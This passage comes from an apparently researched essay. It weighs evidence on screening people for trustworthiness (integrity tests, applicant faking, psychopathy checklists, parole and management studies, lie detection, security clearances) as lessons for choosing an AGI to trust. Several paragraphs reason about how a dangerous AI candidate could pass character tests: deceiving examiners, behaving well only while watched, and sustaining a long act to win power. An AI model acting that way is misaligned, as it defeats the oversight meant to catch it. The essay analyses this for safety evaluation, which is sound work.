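|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | | 0 | 20 |
| Overt tests, misconduct in outside evidence | Ones and colleagues | 0.39 | 43 |
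| Personality-based tests, misconduct in outside evidence | Ones and colleagues | 0.29 | 36 |
| Overt tests, detected theft | Ones and colleagues | 0.13 | 27 |
| All integrity tests, self-reported misconduct | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.42 | 45 |
| All integrity tests, employee records | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.15 | 28 |
| All integrity tests, reports by others | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.11 | 26 |

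The lower estimates drew two replies in the same journal. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, said that the new results confirmed a meaningful link with misconduct, and blamed the cautious conclusions on the study's limited scope. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data, included scales that weren't integrity tests and contained mistakes. The new team answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards.

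Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted job performance with a validity of 0.27 in studies by test publishers, but only 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Ones and colleagues had checked for bias by comparing published with unpublished results, and found practically no difference. But a test company's favorable results could be in either group, so that comparison doesn't show whether results depend on who did the research.

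In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) tried to find out why the two analyses disagreed, but couldn't. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem while re-estimating how well many hiring methods predict job performance. The two analyses of integrity tests each used about two dozen studies of applicants, with roughly 7,000 people in each set, yet their raw correlations were 0.25 and 0.11.

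Researchers then correct such raw figures for two problems. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with them, so researchers divide the raw figure by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.56, a correlation of 0.11 becomes about 0.15. Employers also tend not to hire people with poor scores, which leaves a narrower range of scores to study. Correcting for this as well raised the lower estimate to 0.18 and the higher one to 0.44. Sackett and colleagues settled on a weighted average of 0.31, but averaging two results that can't both be right does little to resolve the disagreement. Nobody has explained the gap, and the 1993 article does not list its studies in enough detail for others to check. The 0.31 average also concerns job performance, so it does not show which team was right about misconduct.

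### Police recruits and structured interviews

Clinical inventories have a mixed record of predicting problems among police recruits. Early studies often linked high MMPI scores for impulsive, rule-breaking tendencies to later problems on the job. But Corey, Sellbom and Ben-Porath report in *Risks associated with overcontrolled behavior in police officer recruits* that some more recent studies found no link, and some found that recruits with lower scores had more problems. A very low score may mean that a recruit is calm and reliable, or unusually guarded.

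Other results are more favorable. Palo Alto University's *Fit to wear the badge?* summarizes a study that combined a version of the MMPI with another personality inventory. Each test improved on the other's predictions, explaining as much as 12 percent more of the variation in some outcomes, such as officers' problems in dealing with citizens. The study suggested cutoffs of 55 and 60 on scales related to problem behavior. The average on these scales is 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and clinicians usually start to worry at 65. A department that used these cutoffs would turn away people whom a clinician would consider normal, which may be sensible for a job that involves carrying a gun.

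Structured interviews predicted job performance best in the 2022 comparison. Sackett and colleagues estimated their validity at 0.42, against 0.19 for both unstructured interviews and conscientiousness questionnaires. Asking about conscientiousness specifically at work raised the questionnaire figure to 0.25. An interviewer who correctly identifies a capable worker may still be wrong about whether that worker is honest, especially since most applicants fake to some degree in interviews (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020, *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews*) and some manipulative people are particularly good at it.

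### How much applicants fake

Applicants describe themselves more favorably than people with nothing at stake. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only slightly higher on extraversion and openness. The pattern differed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to what they think the employer wants.

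Applicants might score higher than comparison groups simply because they have better characters. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, controlled for this by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test twice, once as applicants and once with little at stake. People still scored higher as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) reports the difference as 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness, enough to lift an average person above about 72 percent of people who have no reason to exaggerate.

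Exaggeration can change whom the employer hires, because some applicants exaggerate more than others and so rise in the ranking. Hu and Connelly found that ranks were less consistent, and scores more inflated, in studies that tested people first as applicants. This is a particular problem for a test of honesty. If honest applicants admit their faults and dishonest ones deny theirs, faking hides the difference the employer wants to find.

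Ones and colleagues thought the problem was tolerable because the applicants in their studies had good reason to lie and their scores still predicted misconduct. But a newer meta-analysis of personality tests in general, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025), found that in matched studies validity was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when the results could affect people's jobs. If a test of misconduct lost as much validity, the employer in the example above would turn away about 26 of the 100 wrongdoers instead of 35, which is still slightly better than rejecting applicants at random.

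Employers have several ways to discourage faking:

- They can warn applicants that they may detect lies and punish them. ITB Academic Tests cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations. But warnings may make honest, self-critical people anxious, and an employer who claims to catch every lie is telling one.
- They can use forced-choice questions, which make applicants choose between equally attractive statements, such as being a reliable team player or an effective problem-solver. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, compared matched versions of the same tests. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and ordinary ratings by 0.75. For the traits that a job called for, the figures were 0.61 and 0.99.
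- They can add a lie scale, with items such as "I have never lied in my life." Hardly anyone can truthfully agree, so someone who agrees with many such items is probably exaggerating. ITB Academic Tests reports that using these scales to correct personality scores often fails to improve their validity and may reduce it.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found less inflation in forced-choice scores, only 0.06 overall. Speer and colleagues' comparison better isolates the effect of the format, because they used only studies with matched versions of both kinds of test. They also found that forced-choice tests kept more of their validity when people faked.

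A conditional reasoning test should be harder to fake, because applicants don't know what its questions are really about. Sackett says this works only until people discover the test's purpose. An AI model that had read the research on these tests would already know their purpose.

### Applicants with chatbots

Someone who can't work out the best answers can now ask a chatbot. In an early experiment described in *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023), GPT-4 had to fake two personality tests. It did better than 99.6 percent of students on one test and 91.8 percent on the other, which people find harder to fake.

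A later experiment by Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, had a less clear result. It compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT, and without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently beat the people. The researchers also used an overclaiming questionnaire, which catches people who claim to know about things that don't exist. Coaching reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming scores, so someone who knew about the fake items could help ChatGPT avoid claiming to know them.

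Fewer applicants seem to have used chatbots than these experiments might suggest. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024 whether they had used AI on a test of abilities and other traits. Fewer than 3 percent said they had used only AI, though up to 19 percent reported combining it with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second group of 3,356 applicants a year later. Warnings reduced reported use in both groups, but some applicants who were warned might have cheated anyway and not admitted it.

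Dabdoub and Pool (2026), in *Testing After ChatGPT*, examined test scores instead of relying on self-reports. They found almost no change in applicants' average scores on one personality test and two cognitive tests after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The data covered more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after the release, according to the assessment company Deeper Signals. The company adds that copying questions into a chatbot was inconvenient because one test had a time limit and the personality items appeared one at a time. The data end in early 2025, before AI agents could reliably operate a browser and fill in a form for someone.

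### The misconduct that nobody finds

All these validity figures depend on a record of who misbehaved. Company records include only misconduct that someone discovered, so they are most complete for people who are bad at hiding it.

A hypothetical company has 100 thieves on its staff. Eighty are careless, and managers eventually catch 40 of them. The other 20 are careful and never get caught. An integrity test given before hiring had flagged 60 of the careless thieves as risky, including 30 of the 40 who later got caught, but none of the careful ones. Researchers checking the test against company records would find that it had identified 75 percent of the known thieves, though it had identified only 60 percent of all the thieves. They would also count the 20 careful thieves as honest employees whom the test had correctly passed.

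Undetected misconduct can also make a test look worse than it is. If managers catch thieves mostly by luck, many thieves with bad scores will have clean records, and the correlation between scores and recorded theft will fall. Ones and colleagues recognized this problem but said they couldn't tell from their data how large it was. It may partly explain why validity for detected theft is so low. But detection isn't entirely luck, because careless and impulsive people are easier to catch, and integrity tests measure both traits.

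Self-reports include some misconduct that nobody discovered, but only what people are willing to admit. A person who lied on the test to get the job has much the same reason to lie about stealing afterward. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated at about 0.50 with actual behavior, so self-reports are some evidence of misconduct. Still, people careful enough to keep their misconduct out of the company's records are likely to leave it out of their self-reports too.

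One result seems to go against this worry. Ones and colleagues found that the tests' validity for misconduct was 0.68 in complex jobs and 0.43 in simple ones. They had expected the tests to do worse in complex jobs, where applicants may be better at lying and employees better at hiding misconduct. They speculated that people in complex jobs get less supervision and so have more chances to misbehave, which might make misconduct easier to measure. But the figure for complex jobs comes from only 2,246 people, and those studies too could count only misconduct that somebody had found or admitted.

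Researchers also rarely learn what rejected applicants would have done. *Incremental validity of the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire* examined 1,687 police candidates but had data on later conduct for only 397 of those hired. Statistical corrections can estimate the missing results if the rejected candidates would have followed the same pattern as the others.

Cannell's simbox would avoid part of this problem, since its observers see what agents do in private. They could also let agents with bad scores live out their lives in the simulation and check whether the scores were right.

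## Why do manipulative people pass?

Screening most needs to stop people like the careful thief who does well on an integrity test and never gets caught. Psychologists have studied such people mainly as examples of psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and weak remorse, often with impulsive antisocial conduct. They have studied how psychopathic people do with parole boards and employers, and whether they lie better than other people.

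The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley and his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). The mask is the first impression his patients made of being confident, likable and better adjusted than most psychiatric patients. Only their conduct over time showed how much was wrong. Cleckley didn't describe them as especially violent or cruel. The association with serious crime came later, from researchers who worked with prisoners. Most of the evidence now suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree.

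### A checklist developed in prisons

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed the most widely used measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), by studying prisoners. A trained clinician interviews the person, reads the files and rates 20 items, which can take three hours. Each item scores 0 if it doesn't apply, 1 if it partly applies and 2 if it clearly does, so the total runs from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for calling someone psychopathic is 30. Eighteen of the items fall into two groups.

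| Group | Items | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal and emotional | Superficial charm, inflated self-worth, habitual lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, refusal to accept responsibility | 16 |
| Antisocial and impulsive | Need for excitement, living off others, lack of realistic goals, impulsiveness, irresponsibility, poor self-control, early behavior problems, juvenile delinquency, failure on conditional release, many kinds of crime | 20 |
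| Neither | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

Someone who scored 2 on every interpersonal and emotional item and 0 on everything else would get 16 points, about half the threshold, so a screener who relied on the threshold would let them through. This person would be a charming, remorseless liar who planned ahead, held down a job and had no criminal record.

The same difficulty appears when researchers use the PCL-R to predict crime. Total scores predict later offenses about as well as integrity tests predict misconduct at work, with a correlation of about 0.25. Most of that comes from the antisocial and impulsive items, which correlated with later crime at between 0.19 and 0.30 in several meta-analyses. The interpersonal and emotional items correlated at only 0.10 to 0.21, and in one comparison of nine risk scales they predicted violence no better than chance. The antisocial items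 predict better partly because several of them count past offenses, and people who have committed many crimes tend to commit more.

The psychologist Daryl Kroner and two colleagues put the items from the PCL-R and three other risk scales into a coffee can and drew items at random to make four new scales. The random scales predicted new convictions among released prisoners about as well as the originals. The PCL-R therefore seems to predict crime mainly by picking up the same signs of a disorderly, criminal life as the other scales. Some charming and callous people may never break the law, and others, like the careful thieves, may never get caught. So a screener who looks for impulsiveness and past trouble will learn little about a patient candidate, or about a new AGI that has no past.

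Clinicians also find the interpersonal and emotional items the hardest to rate consistently. In American court cases about whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences, prosecution experts have scored offenders about one standard deviation higher than defense experts have. According to one estimate, only about 45 percent of the variation in such scores reflected real differences between offenders. Most of the rest came from the habits of individual raters and from which side had hired them.

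In a meta-analysis of 11 studies from German-speaking countries, covering 2,412 offenders, about 27 percent of those who went on to commit another violent offense had scored above the PCL-R's cutoff (its sensitivity), and about 88 percent of those who didn't had scored below it (its specificity). The PCL-R therefore missed about 73 percent of the violent reoffenders. Many of them were probably not psychopathic, since people also turn violent because they are drunk, desperate or easily provoked. The PCL-R may have measured psychopathy correctly in these people and still not helped predict their violence.

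### In front of a parole board

A parole hearing is a test of character. Prisoners know that the board hopes to see remorse and realistic plans, and those who seem to have them may be released early. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, examined the files of 310 male federal offenders in Canada. They grouped the men by PCL-R score and type of offense, and recorded each man's history of conditional release.

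The psychopathic men had committed more violent and nonviolent offenses than the others, yet they were about 2.5 times as likely to win conditional release. The pattern held for both sex offenders and other criminals.

In their abstract, the researchers attribute this to psychopathic offenders' great skill at persuading parole boards, and they call for special training for people who deal with such offenders. This explanation is plausible, but files show a board's decision more clearly than its reasons. Some of these men may have behaved well in prison or presented unusually good plans for life outside, though that could also have been part of the manipulation.

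Porter and his colleagues expected the psychopathic men to do badly after release, and they describe this group's rate of reoffending as high. An earlier study, *Investigation of the Criminal and Conditional Release Profiles of Canadian Federal Offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001), followed the criminal careers of 317 offenders, 93 of whom scored in the psychopathic range. Throughout adulthood, high scorers failed on release significantly faster than low scorers. Low scorers did better on release as they got older, while high scorers did worse. Together, the two studies suggest that boards were more willing to release the men who were more likely to fail.

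In their 2001 study, Porter, Birt and Boer also found no sign that these men's charges led to convictions less often as they gained experience. The conviction rate should have fallen if the men had been learning to talk their way out of trouble. They may have been persuasive in a hearing but unable to manipulate the legal system as a whole, where police and prosecutors have evidence that doesn't depend on the impression a suspect makes.

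*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) found that psychopathy predicted whether sex offenders would reoffend, but their behavior in treatment did not. An earlier, well-known finding had seemed to show that psychopathic offenders could fool their therapists. Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree had reported that men who scored higher on psychopathy and behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a new serious offense. The 2005 paper followed the same men for longer, with more complete police data, and found that good behavior in treatment was neither a warning sign nor a reason for reassurance.

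### Among managers

Not all psychopathic people end up in prison. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 managers and other professionals whom seven American companies had picked for management development programs. Paul Babiak, a consultant to the companies, completed a PCL-R for each person from personnel records, his own notes, and conversations with the person's bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He sometimes had up to two years of information.

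Four out of five of the 203 scored between 0 and 3, compared with an average of about 22 for male offenders. But eight people, or 3.9 percent, scored 30 or more. To compare the group with the general public, the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist. On that version, 3 percent of the corporate group reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of a community sample.

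In their companies' own assessments, people with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They got worse ratings for management style (−0.49) and teamwork (−0.71), and worse performance appraisals from their bosses (−0.41). Apart from the appraisals, the ratings came from anonymous observers, usually chosen by the managers being rated.

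These poor ratings seem to have done the high scorers little harm. Nine people scored 25 or more, and seven of them held management posts, including two vice presidents and two directors. Some companies regarded high scorers as future leaders despite their reviews. During the study, the companies dismissed two people for poor performance, and neither had a high psychopathy score. They put two high scorers on probation, and both took legal action against their employers.

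Babiak and colleagues think that executives often choose future leaders by gut feeling, and so mistake charm for leadership, manipulation for persuasion and a lack of emotion for coolness under pressure. Once executives have decided someone has potential, bad reviews don't seem to change their minds.

The study's most quoted figure rests on eight people, and Babiak did all the scoring himself. He had also talked to many of the managers' coworkers, so his scores and the companies' ratings may partly reflect the same opinions. The way the companies chose people could also have produced some of the contrast. If a company promotes people for either charm or results, those with poor results will tend to be charming, because people with neither weren't promoted. Psychopathy scores had almost no correlation with rank across the whole group, so the study gives no evidence that psychopathic traits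 speed up a career.

### How common is the problem?

A 2019 meta-analysis of 92 studies by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic traits were only somewhat more likely to become leaders. The researchers called claims that executive suites are full of psychopaths overblown (Iowa State University, 2018). People with these traits were also slightly less effective as leaders, according to Medical News Today, though both correlations were weak.

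Women with psychopathic traits got worse evaluations as leaders, but men did not. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the three researchers wrote that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organizations are failing to screen out men with dangerous psychopathic tendencies when they choose leaders.

A weak correlation is reassuring about the average boss, but it is less relevant to a developer choosing one AGI to copy. Dangerous people could be rare among human managers because few of them apply, even if almost nothing would stop one who did. Byrnes expects most candidates from a careless AGI project to be dangerous, so a developer couldn't count on dangerous candidates being rare.

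### Do they lie better, or only more often?

Most people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Without special training or equipment, they were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They judged 47 percent of the lies to be lies, but they also judged 39 percent of the true statements to be lies, so their suspicion was weak evidence that someone was lying.

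Police officers, judges, psychologists and others whose work involves catching liars are hardly better at it than other people. In one meta-analysis, their accuracy averaged about 55.5 percent, against 54.2 percent for others. Participants' confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy. So a hiring interviewer who feels sure that an applicant is sincere has learned little from that feeling, but may learn a good deal by checking the applicant's claims against records.

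People may fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to look for. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared these explanations and found that people judging honesty strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. But a review of 158 possible signs of lying found that most had no connection with it and the rest were generally weak. If so, teaching examiners to watch for better signs can help only a little.

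Bond and DePaulo describe a common stereotype of liars as tormented people who fidget and avoid eye contact. An honest applicant who badly wants the job may fit this stereotype better than a liar who feels no shame. That would give psychopathic people an advantage even if they had no special talent for inventing lies.

The outcome of a judgment also depends more on the speaker than on the judge. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* reports that people differ fairly consistently in how easily their lies can be detected, with a reliability of 0.58, while judges differ less consistently in how readily they believe people, with a reliability of 0.30. According to *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, effective liars seem trustworthy whether or not they are telling the truth.

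Experiments have mostly failed to show that psychopathic people are among these effective liars. In *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had 75 adults play a lying game in groups of five. On each turn, one player spoke for about half a minute for or against something like animal testing, and the others judged whether this was the speaker's real opinion. The best liars and the best judges could win £50. Players with more psychopathic traits were no harder to catch, and the judges were right only 51.5 percent of the time. Players who considered lying more acceptable lied somewhat more successfully, perhaps because they had practiced more.

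In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, Verschuere and in ´t Hout (2016) tested violent offenders in the Netherlands, because ordinary volunteers may include too few strongly psychopathic people to reveal a difference. The men answered simple yes-or-no questions quickly, and a computer told them each time whether to lie, tell the truth or choose for themselves. They made errors on 32 percent of the lies and 18 percent of the true answers, and they took about a tenth of a second longer to lie. Men with more psychopathic traits didn't find lying reliably easier.

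The men did differ in how often they chose to lie. They started with €5 and lost money for slow or wrong answers, so lying usually cost them money. When free to choose, the most manipulative third lied 31 percent of the time and the least manipulative third 10 percent. The task was artificial and there was nobody to persuade, but the result suggests that manipulative people may differ from others more in how willing they are to lie than in how well they do it.

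People who are willing to lie may become good at it with practice. *Psychopaths are Better at Learning to Lie*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which 52 students had two training sessions. Before training, students with strong psychopathic traits were no better at lying than those with weak traits. They improved with training, while the students with weak traits lied no faster than before. The study was small and measured performance on a laboratory task, so it doesn't show that these students would fool an interviewer.

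This helps explain the parole results. If parole boards detect lies about as badly as everyone else, a psychopathic prisoner may not need to be an exceptional liar. An average lie would often work, and a prisoner willing to claim remorse he doesn't feel would have an advantage over one who admits his doubts. An AGI might likewise get past human examiners without a superhuman talent for deception.

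### When a measurement becomes a contest

The person taking a character test can affect the result. The test becomes a contest when that person knows which answer the tester wants, has a reason to give it and is able to produce it. If any of these conditions is missing, the test can still work much like a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

Tests of ability are usually hard to fake because giving the right answer takes the ability being tested. A driver taking an eye test knows the examiner wants the right letters but can't read them out without seeing them, so the test works even on someone determined to cheat, unless that person has memorized the chart. A character test is easier to fake because anyone who understands honesty can give the honest person's answer without being honest, as Byrnes's high-functioning sociopaths could.

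The Dutch offenders had little reason to fake their answers when Verschuere and in ´t Hout measured their psychopathic traits, because their pay didn't depend on these answers. The questionnaire included the statement "I have the ability to con people by using my charm and smile", and some of the men agreed with statements like this. They could easily have denied them, as a job applicant probably would.

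The managers Babiak studied had plenty to gain from seeming trustworthy. Under his agreement with the companies, the managers weren't told the exact nature of the research, so they went on presenting themselves as future leaders without knowing that anyone was rating them for psychopathy. The eight who scored 30 or more on his checklist had all passed their companies' selection process.

A candidate can game a character test if it knows it is being tested, wants to pass, and can easily produce the right answers. A test designer can try to prevent this by removing one of these conditions. Cannell's simbox removes the first, because the agents don't know that anyone is testing them. The second is harder to remove when the test is for deciding whom to trust with power, since a candidate that wants power will want to pass. The remaining option is to make the right answers hard to produce, usually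 by requiring a long period of good conduct instead of a good interview.

A dangerous candidate who behaves well gives up chances to cheat, but may accept that loss to win a trusted position. Suppose the position is worth 60 units to each of two such candidates. The impulsive one loses 10 units for each month of good behavior, so has reason to behave for up to six months. The patient one loses only 1 unit a month, so has reason to behave for up to five years. A one-year trial would expose the impulsive candidate but pass the patient one. If the position were worth 600 units, the impulsive candidate would have reason to behave for five years and the patient one for fifty. Dangerous candidates therefore have reason to keep up the act for longer when the test protects more power.

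Real people don't calculate so neatly, and impulsive people often fail even when waiting would benefit them. But the example helps explain why the antisocial and impulsive items on the PCL-R account for most of its predictive power. Those items identify people who find it hard to behave well for long, and people who find it easy are less likely to leave a record.

Screening also changes which dangerous candidates remain. Suppose 20 dangerous people apply, of whom 15 are impulsive and 5 are controlled manipulators, and a test stops 12 of the impulsive ones but none of the manipulators. Eight get through instead of 20, which is an improvement, but five of those eight are manipulators. Examiners who learn to recognize dangerous people from the 12 they caught will look for impulsiveness, which most of the remaining eight don't show.

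The most useful evidence may come from people whom the candidate can't impress all the time. Coworkers who rated Babiak's high scorers gave them good marks for communication but said they worked badly in a team.

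## Do background checks and insider-threat programs catch what tests miss?

Coworkers and neighbors often know things about a person that no test would reveal, so US investigators talk to them before the government gives someone access to its most sensitive secrets. Investigators also search the person's records, and the government keeps checking after the person starts work. These checks find many people with debts, drinking problems or arrests they didn't mention. They have been much less effective at finding people who carefully hid their loyalties. In several of the best-known cases, colleagues noticed that something was wrong, but their organization did too little about it.

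### What investigators look for

A candidate for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For the most sensitive jobs, they also interview the candidate and people such as supervisors, neighbors and former spouses. Some agencies add a polygraph, whose accuracy is disputed.

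An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the candidate is an acceptable risk, using the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The guidelines list 13 areas of concern. Three are about loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and preference for another country. The other ten are sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of computers.

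Adjudicators consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, and whether it is likely to happen again, rather than adding up points. Someone who ran up large debts during an illness ten years ago and has since paid them off may well get a clearance, while someone with smaller debts from a gambling habit may not. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, but they can approve a person with a warning or with measures to manage a particular risk.

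ODNI acknowledges that "there is no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators can only look for signs of disloyalty, such as support for sabotage or for a group that wants to overthrow the government. A candidate who shows none of these signs may be loyal, may never have had a chance to be disloyal, or may have been careful. The process also depends on candidates to provide relevant information about themselves. Investigators can check an address or a debt, but they have no record to check for a private promise to a foreign intelligence officer.

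### Most known spies already had clearances

The US Defense Department founded a research center, PERSEREC, after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The center keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage and related offenses. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 people. She classes 186 as classic spies, who generally passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to. The table gives their position when they began spying.

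| Access to secrets when the spying began | Classic spies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 134 | 72% |
| Used what they had learned under an earlier clearance | 10 | 5% |
| Relied on an accomplice with access | 20 | 11% |
| Had no clearance | 13 | 7% |
| Unknown | 9 | 5% |

Most of these people had therefore passed a background investigation before they started spying. Many were probably loyal at the time, and no test could have detected a plan they hadn't made yet. About half of the offenders who began after 1990 were at least 40, compared with a quarter of those who began earlier. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a Top Secret clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he began taking classified documents home to help answer her questions. He had to report his foreign contacts, and he listed her under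 a masculine version of her name.

A smaller number sought access in order to spy. Herbig says several of the 13 people without clearances were applying for one or planning to. In one of her cases, Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and then to the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any secrets.

Cuba had more success. Its intelligence service recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student in Washington. She recruited her friend Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Cuban official also recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, and told Kendall to find a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and the couple spied for Cuba for about 30 years.

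People who agreed to spy before they got their clearances may be more common than the table suggests. Neither Velazquez nor Kendall Myers appears on Herbig's list of offenders who had no clearance when they began, so some of the spies in the table's first row may also belong to this group. Like company records of theft, the database also misses the people who are best at hiding, and these may include agents who prepared for secrecy from the start.

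### Checking people after they start work

Because people change, the government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. Officials came to see this as inadequate, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*. An employee who got into serious debt soon after one investigation might not face another for years.

The replacement is continuous vetting, in which computers search official records for new problems and alert security staff. In one part of the system, Rap Back, the FBI keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies the employer if police later arrest that person. In February, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, extended Rap Back to more contractors (DCSA, 2026). After an alert, the agency can help the employee sort out the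 problem, or suspend or revoke the employee's clearance (Biometric Update, *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems*).

By 2025 the government had enrolled all its national security personnel in continuous vetting, according to official figures cited in *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. By then continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the whole federal workforce, and officials aim to cover everyone by September 2028, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council. The council, which runs the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous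 vetting were late.

The system produces many alerts. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in a single quarter, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026). The department classed 92 percent of them as low risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high risk. At DCSA, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The agency has started using AI for very small decisions, which then go to a human, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). Delays can also hurt innocent people. A contractor told officials that unresolved alerts had kept some of its employees from moving to new jobs.

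Slow investigations also encourage agencies to let people start work before their investigations are finished. GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances generally took longer each year from 2022 to 2025. They have become faster since, but in the spring of 2026 DCSA still took 82 days on average to investigate people for high-risk jobs, against a goal of 45. According to the council's incomplete data, about 80 percent of new workers start after a preliminary decision based on their forms, their fingerprints and a few of the most useful records.

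Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. An inspector general reported in September 2026 that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Homeland Security officials denied that these employees had spent years in national security positions without proper vetting.

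The council mainly measures speed, enrollment, and the number of alerts, which show whether the system is running but not how many future spies it stops. An employee with a steady income, no arrests, and a secret loyalty to another government may never set off an alert.

### People who work with nuclear weapons

The US military keeps a closer watch on people who handle nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers jobs involving the weapons, their command systems and their special nuclear material. Members must be mentally stable, alert, competent and reliable (ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025)). A certifying official, usually the person's commander, approves each member and can suspend or remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

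According to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*, commanders, doctors, personnel staff and fellow members are all responsible for watching for problems, on and off duty. Members must also report changes in their own lives that could affect their work. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes drowsiness may have to tell the commander, who can take the patient off nuclear duties until the treatment ends.

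Under the program, the military disqualified roughly 3 to 5 percent of certified personnel each year between 1975 and 1990, according to figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams. Common reasons included alcohol and drug abuse, negligence and poor mental health. These figures are old and come from a much larger nuclear force, so the present rate could be quite different.

A high removal rate doesn't show how many disasters the program prevented. Most of the people removed would probably never have harmed anyone deliberately, though a drunk or exhausted technician can do harm by accident. The threat of removal also gives members a reason to hide their problems. A missile officer who reports depression may lose an assignment he might have kept by saying nothing. Temporary suspension gives members less reason to hide problems, since they can return to duty after treatment.

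The program also depends on people's willingness to report their friends. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at a Montana base, whose jobs were covered by the program, had cheated on their proficiency tests or known that others were cheating. According to GAO, two reviews of the nuclear forces that year found problems with leadership, morale, policy and procedures. If nearly everyone in a unit breaks the same rule, the commander won't learn of it through their daily contact with one another.

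### From a grievance to a betrayal

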